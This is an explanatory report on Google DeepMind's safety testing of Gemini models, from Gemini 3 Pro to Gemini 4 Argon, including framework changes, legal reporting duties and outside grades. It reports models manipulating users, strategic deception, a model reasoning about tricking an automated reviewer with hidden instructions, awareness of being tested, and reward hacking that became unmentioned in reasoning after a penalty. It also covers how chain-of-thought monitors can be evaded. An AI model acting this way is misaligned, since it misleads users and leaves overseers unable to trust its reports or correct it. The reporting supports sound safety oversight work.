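In a separate automated test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than 2.5 Pro, even without instructions to persuade. Google found no sign that this made it more effective. The experiment with people is a sensible start, but it provides little evidence about the effects of talking to a model for months, or about decisions more important than signing a petition. Google described its work on this risk as exploratory.

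### AI research: an average above the human solution

Google again tested AI research ability with machine learning tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark, leaving out two of the seven because they require internet access. Gemini 3 Pro had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and Google counted the best attempt on most tasks. The model roughly doubled the Gemini 2.5 models' scores on two tasks and scored about the same on the rest.

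Google wrote in November that the combined score was "substantially below" the alert threshold, and in February 2026 it reported the score as 1.04. This means the model's best attempts were, on average, slightly better than the human solutions. It does not mean the model is as good as a researcher, who also has to choose problems and carry out projects over months.

But the result weakens one of Google's arguments, because 1.04 is hard to call a low score. Google reasoned that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of research, so a model that scores low on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. The argument now depends on Google's alert threshold, which the company has not published.

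### Deception and awareness of being tested

Google also retested the two abilities a model would need to undermine human control. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness (understanding its own situation) and 1 of 4 in stealth (avoiding oversight). One stealth challenge put the model in a customer support job where breaking the rules saved time but occasional checks could catch the violation.

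The most worrying finding came from outside testers, who reported "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. They tested, among other things, whether the model deceived users or developers about what it had done. Google's specialists accepted that users could encounter this behavior in rare cases when the model worked as an agent, but they judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness.

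This argument is reasonable for Gemini 3 Pro, but it gives no reason to think a later model with the same tendency and better abilities would be safe. Google also did not describe the circumstances of the deception or say how often it occurred.

Google also found test transcripts in which the model recognized that it was in an artificial environment. In one, its written reasoning raised the possibility of tricking an automated reviewer with hidden instructions. A good result is less reassuring if the model can tell it is being tested, because it might behave differently elsewhere. Google looked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) and found none.

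The search relied partly on reading the model's reasoning, so Google also checked the reasoning itself. By its measures, 99.98% of the reasoning samples were understandable. With minor exceptions, Google had not rewarded the model based on the content of its reasoning, so training was less likely to teach it to hide anything.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro: a stronger model with a shorter document

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google ran a full set of FSF tests, mostly in Deep Think mode, but published the results only as a table in the model card. At the end of July, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed only one FSF report, for Gemini 3 Pro.

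The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, called the card "thin" and wrote that the model had reached several alert thresholds. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) lists only one as reached, for cybersecurity, and the model was still below the cyber CCL.

The complaint that the card lacked detail is fair. Google wrote that cyber capabilities had increased since Gemini 3 Pro, but did not say how many challenges the new model solved. Gemini 3 Pro's failure on all 13 full attacks had been the main published evidence that it was below the CCL, and readers could not find out whether the new model had completed any of them. Google did report that Deep Think mode was no better at cyber tasks, and considerably worse after accounting for the extra computation.

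The model's RE-Bench score rose to 1.27. On one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google had given weakness in situational awareness and stealth as its reason not to fear severe harm from deception. Within three months, situational awareness had clearly improved, with the new model succeeding almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model could solve consistently. Its stealth results were similar to those of Gemini 3 Pro.

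### FSF 3.1: a lower threshold and a narrower trigger

On 17 April 2026, Google published version 3.1 of the framework, which introduced two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks on that scale. It reaches the other level if it has enough stealth and situational awareness that it might undermine human control.

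Google defines this second level in almost the same words as the lower of two CCLs for the same risk in FSF 3.0, so it in effect moved an existing threshold into a lower category. It dropped the higher CCL. The change may still make the rules stricter in practice, because Google had described the old CCLs as illustrations and attached no release conditions to them. A model that reaches the new TCL must now undergo regular risk assessments, which also cover high-risk uses inside the company.

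FSF 3.1 also recommends a new, stronger security standard, Security Level 2+, for models that reach a misuse CCL. It adds protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock intrusion monitoring. Google can still accept weaker security if, for example, it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

The rule on later versions of a model received less attention. Under FSF 3.0, Google would assess a new version if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under FSF 3.1, Google would assess such a version only if it also believed the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This saves work on upgrades unrelated to dangerous capabilities, but it gives Google more discretion to decide that a stronger model needs no new assessment.

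In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, judged the new version an improvement overall, particularly the TCLs and the security standard. The reviewer also found several gaps. Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm, or which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth threshold. The new governance section does not specify who can block a release.

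### The Flash models

Google's next general-purpose releases were Flash models, and for most of them Google relied on tests of an earlier model. The dates below come from Google DeepMind's index of model cards.

| Model | Date of card | Basis for the FSF findings | FSF report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Full tests | Yes, at launch |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | Results for 3 Pro | No |
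| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Full tests | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Results for 3.1 Pro, with extra cyber tests | No |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | Results for 3.1 Pro, with extra cyber tests | No |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | Full assessment under FSF 3.1 | Yes, after launch |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Results for 3.7 Flash | No |

Deep Think had its own 20-page card in the previous generation but not in this one. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google wrote only that FSF results in Deep Think mode were "consistent" with those for the ordinary model.

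Relying on earlier tests makes sense when the new model is weaker, which is the reason Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) gives for using the Gemini 3 Pro results. The case for doing so is less clear for the two models that followed 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) acknowledges that the model "excels at agents and coding" but reports no material increase in the abilities that the FSF covers.

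Google used the same argument for the next model, although the benchmark scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) were further ahead of 3.1 Pro's. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% and 3.1 Pro 42.6%. On a test of long software projects, the scores were 49% and 12%. These are not tests of dangerous capabilities, but machine learning engineering is close to one of the FSF's risk areas. Google reported extra tests only for cybersecurity, so outsiders had no results to check its claim about AI research against. Neither card has a finding on the TCLs, which did not exist when Google tested 3.1 Pro.

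Google did assess the next model in full. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model passed the alert thresholds for both cybersecurity and CBRN, without reaching a TCL or CCL. Some of the experts who tested it obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of two CBRN attack scenarios. Google still placed the model below the CCL because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it toward some details. This at least shows that a model could reach the redefined CBRN alert threshold.

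The model had triggered the warning for severe CBRN harm, yet Google ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that it had reached the TCL, which is for lesser harm. This is puzzling, and Google did not explain it in the card, though the two levels may involve different attack scenarios. Google also wrote that the model could detect when it was in a test but could not get around the test's restrictions.

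At launch, Google DeepMind promised that a separate FSF report would follow "shortly", and by early September the model card linked to one. The delay was much less serious than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the card already included the main findings. Still, the report came later relative to launch than it had for Gemini 3 Pro, even though the new model had triggered two alerts.

Gemini 3.8 Flash followed about three weeks later. In *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind again relied on FSF results from the model's predecessor. The rate of policy violations in languages other than English rose by 5.4 percentage points, which Google called a slight regression.

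### What the law now requires Google to publish

Google's earlier promises to report on its models were voluntary and had no deadlines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, made reporting a legal requirement with a deadline. Large developers such as Google must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and review it every year. By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Companies may withhold details to protect trade secrets or security.

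Waiting 22 days to publish a model card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be legally risky. Google might still argue that such a release was not a deployment, because the law excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and Google had called the 2.5 Pro release experimental. The law also requires only summaries, so a table in a model card may be enough, and Google may not have to publish anything as detailed as the Gemini 3 Pro report. In the 3.1 Pro card, Google summarized its assessments and results but referred to outside evaluators only by linking to that report.

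The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google has signed, requires more detail, but most of it doesn't have to be made public. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For their most capable models, they must send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a full report on each model, generally before release. They only have to publish summaries of these documents, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Act separately requires them to publish a summary of the data they used for training.

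Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google did not write a separate framework to meet its duties under the Californian and European rules. The GovAI reviewer tentatively welcomed that decision, seeing no need for a second document.

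## Gemini 4, and how outsiders have rated Google's reporting (to December 2026)

Google released the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, to vetted cybersecurity organizations on 30 September 2026. On 13 October it opened access to everyone and published a model card and a long safety report. In the report, Google said it could not rule out that Argon had reached two CCLs, one for biological misuse and one for cyber misuse. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after a similar finding about CBRN alone.

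Argon was strongest at long tasks that it could carry out by itself. Google reported that it scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a test of extended software engineering work, compared with 74.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) cites VentureBeat's count that Argon led outright on 12 of the 18 benchmarks in Google's charts. Argon could also write up to a million tokens at a time, up from 64,000 for earlier Gemini models.

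### Cyber defenders first

The first outside users were members of Google's Fairwind Program, which had opened on 3 September with a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. By the end of the month, more than 650 organizations had joined, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. They and Google's own teams received a version of Argon without the safeguards against cyber misuse.

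Defenders need a version without guardrails because finding a weakness takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Google said that Argon had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Early access gives defenders time to fix such flaws before attackers can use the same model. However, a dishonest employee or a stolen password at any of the 650 organizations could give attackers access to the unguarded version.

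The delay also gave Google more time to keep strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach".

Riley also reported that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute had received Gemini 2.5 only after the public did. The public cannot tell from access alone which tests officials ran, or whether the results influenced the release. In the Hebrew article *Google unveils a new AI model but is in no hurry to release it to the public*, Ginzburg (2026) reported that the launch came two days after President Trump gathered AI executives to sign a joint safety agreement.

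The general release in October covered developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The public got a model card sooner than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it waited 22 days. But Fairwind members had access to the unguarded version for 13 days before the safety report came out.

### Why the findings did not stop the release

The Frontier Safety Framework does not bar Google from releasing a model that reaches a CCL. In version 3.1, Google sets out a process with five steps:

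1. **Risk identification:** Google works out how a model could contribute to severe harm.
2. **Inherent risk assessment:** It estimates how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. The CCL tests belong here.
3. **Risk mitigation:** It adds safeguards against misuse and theft.
4. **Residual risk assessment:** It judges how much risk remains with those safeguards in place.
5. **Risk acceptance:** It decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

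For Argon, the second step was inconclusive on both CCLs. Google argued in safety cases that its safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable, and released the model on that basis.

This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, since waiting for proof that a model is dangerous could mean adding safeguards too late. But it also makes the release depend almost entirely on the safeguards, and if they fail, users may have a model that can help with a severe attack.

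The evidence about safeguards therefore matters more than it did for earlier models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has an eight-page chapter on whether the safeguards apply to the right range of dangerous requests, whether they withstand jailbreaks, and how serious a successful jailbreak would be. Google assesses cyber misuse separately from chemical and biological misuse. Google had not said how well Deep Think's safeguards performed against its testers.

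People outside Google also tried to jailbreak Argon. Testers can try only the attacks they think of in the time they have, and millions of users may find others. As with Deep Think, Google also monitors use after launch, so it may catch an attack that testers missed.

### Nearly perfect scores

Argon completed all 12 simulated end-to-end cyberattacks in Google's tests. Google had cited Gemini 3 Pro's failure in all 13 of its attacks as evidence that the model was below the cyber CCL, but could not make the same argument for Argon.

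The totals differ, so the two sets of challenges were not identical and the scores do not measure the improvement exactly. A perfect score also does not show how much harder an attack Argon could manage. But success in a simulation does not guarantee success against a real organization, whose staff may notice an intruder and respond.

Argon also solved 14 of 15 challenges in stealth and situational awareness. Gemini 3 Pro had solved four of 15 such challenges. The matching totals suggest that Google used the same set, though it could have replaced some challenges.

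Google can therefore no longer argue, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, that a deceptive model would lack the skills to cause severe harm. The case for Argon's safety has to depend on how the model behaves and whether Google would catch it misbehaving.

The structure of the report reflects this change. Google spends at least 30 pages on loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. That is longer than the entire Gemini 3 Pro report, which was 25 pages. Google spends 12 pages on CBRN and seven on cybersecurity. The chapter on loss of control assesses the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and lists the main assumptions behind Google's conclusions.

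In the same chapter, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although Argon was automating parts of the process with people still involved. Both can be true because speeding up one stage may save little time overall if the next stage still waits for a person.

Argon can automate large parts of ordinary engineering work at Google. According to Riley, thousands of employees were using the model by the end of September. Its agents were helping to convert Zircon, the kernel of Google's Fuchsia operating system, to the programming language Rust. Zircon has more than 800,000 lines of code. In another project, agents rewrote 32,000 lines of a video decoder, which then ran 2.7 times as fast as the earlier Rust version.

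### When a penalty taught a model to cheat silently

Google reported that Argon occasionally tried to cheat in training. AI models learn from automatic scores, and a model can sometimes get a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might exploit a fault in the program that checks its work.

One way to catch it is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Google uses separate monitors that read Argon's reasoning, watch its actions and can stop it if it goes beyond what the user intended. Reading the reasoning works best if the model writes down what it is doing. Penalizing a model for mentioning a forbidden shortcut may teach it to keep taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

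Google had evidence of this from a small training run in which it had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety report:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words related to hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
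| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Cheating had apparently become more common, though anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a model like Argon.

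The result is useful to other developers because this mistake is easy to make and hard to notice afterwards.

Training is one reason to be careful with this kind of monitoring, and a model's control over its own reasoning is another. Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control what it wrote in its reasoning unusually well, better than any other model available in October 2026. Such a model might keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model in February, because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures it, did not yet exist. A high score shows only that a model can control its reasoning when asked, not that it would hide something on its own initiative.

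### Google as its own examiner

One objection to all these findings is that a company has good reason to find a model safe enough to sell after spending heavily on it. Google chose the tests, ran many of them itself and decided what the results meant. It also wrote the safety cases and decided whether to accept them.

Google's main reply, which it also gave for Gemini 3 Pro, is that outside groups test its models using their own methods. The Argon report has sections on independent testing for CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation. Google's own tests also led to two unwelcome findings, which is some evidence that it doesn't design the tests to reassure.

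The reply answers only part of the objection. Outside testers can show that Google has misjudged what a model can do, but Google decides how much risk is acceptable. Google had to justify its safeguards because of the two findings, but it still released the model to everyone two weeks after giving it to the first group of defenders.

### Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

By late November, Google had added Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon to the family. Google DeepMind's index of model cards listed none of them on 23 November. The company was still maintaining the index, since it had an entry for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash dated 5 November.

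Google may still have released the three models with safety documents. The index sometimes covers several models in one entry, and it has no separate entry for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, the first model that Fairwind members received. Google may regard the new models as versions of Argon and rely on Argon's tests. It could also have added them to Argon's card, although the index still dated that card 13 October. The date is only weak evidence against this, because Google added a link to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card after launch without changing the card's date in the index.

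Google has usually published a card even for a model closely related to an earlier one. Some of these cards rely heavily on older ones. For example, Google DeepMind referred readers of the Gemini 3.7 Flash card to the 3.6 Flash card for the rules on acceptable use. A short card like this for each of the three new models would at least show which of Argon's findings apply to it. California's law would require Google to publish more than that if any of the three counts as a new or substantially modified frontier model.

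### Grades from outside

Several organizations grade AI companies on safety or openness. The best-known safety grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. For its *AI Safety Index*, a panel of independent experts grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and plans for controlling AI that is smarter than people.

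The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford University, uses 100 yes-or-no indicators to measure how much a company discloses about the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself and how people use it. Only some of the indicators cover safety testing.

| Index | Edition | Google's result | Google's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | December 2024 | D+ | 2nd of 6 |
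| AI Safety Index | July 2025 | C− | 3rd of 7 |
| AI Safety Index | December 2025 | C | 3rd of 8 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | May 2024 | 47 out of 100 | 12th of 14 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | December 2025 | 41 out of 100 | 5th of 13 |

Google's safety grade rose twice, but its rank fell because OpenAI overtook it. Anthropic came first each time. In both 2025 editions, no company got more than a D for its plans to control very advanced AI, so Google's overall C is weak evidence of how ready it is for the most serious risks.

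The transparency scores are harder to compare because the researchers made the questions more demanding for 2025 and assessed a different group of companies. The average score fell from 58 to 41, much more than Google's, so Google moved from well below the average to level with it without necessarily becoming more open. Google's zero scores in 2025 included one for disclosing the main sources of user data from its own products that it used to build the model, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the index.

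SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, was harsher, giving Google DeepMind 20% in July 2025, behind Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 33% and Meta at 22%. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google did some good safety research but made few firm commitments, and criticized the release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information. Google replied that the ratings did not cover all of its safety work.

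That reply has some merit. Graders rely heavily on public documents and on what companies choose to tell them, so a company can score badly because it keeps good safeguards secret, or may score better than it should because it writes well about weak ones. The results also depend on how each organization weights its questions. All of these grades predate Gemini 4, so none takes account of the Argon report.

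*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines eight release documents and the related safety frameworks from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It treats documentation as stronger when an outsider can trace the path from a model's abilities, through the threshold and safeguards, to the remaining risk and the decision to release. Google has kept some of its alert thresholds secret, which makes this standard hard for Google to meet.
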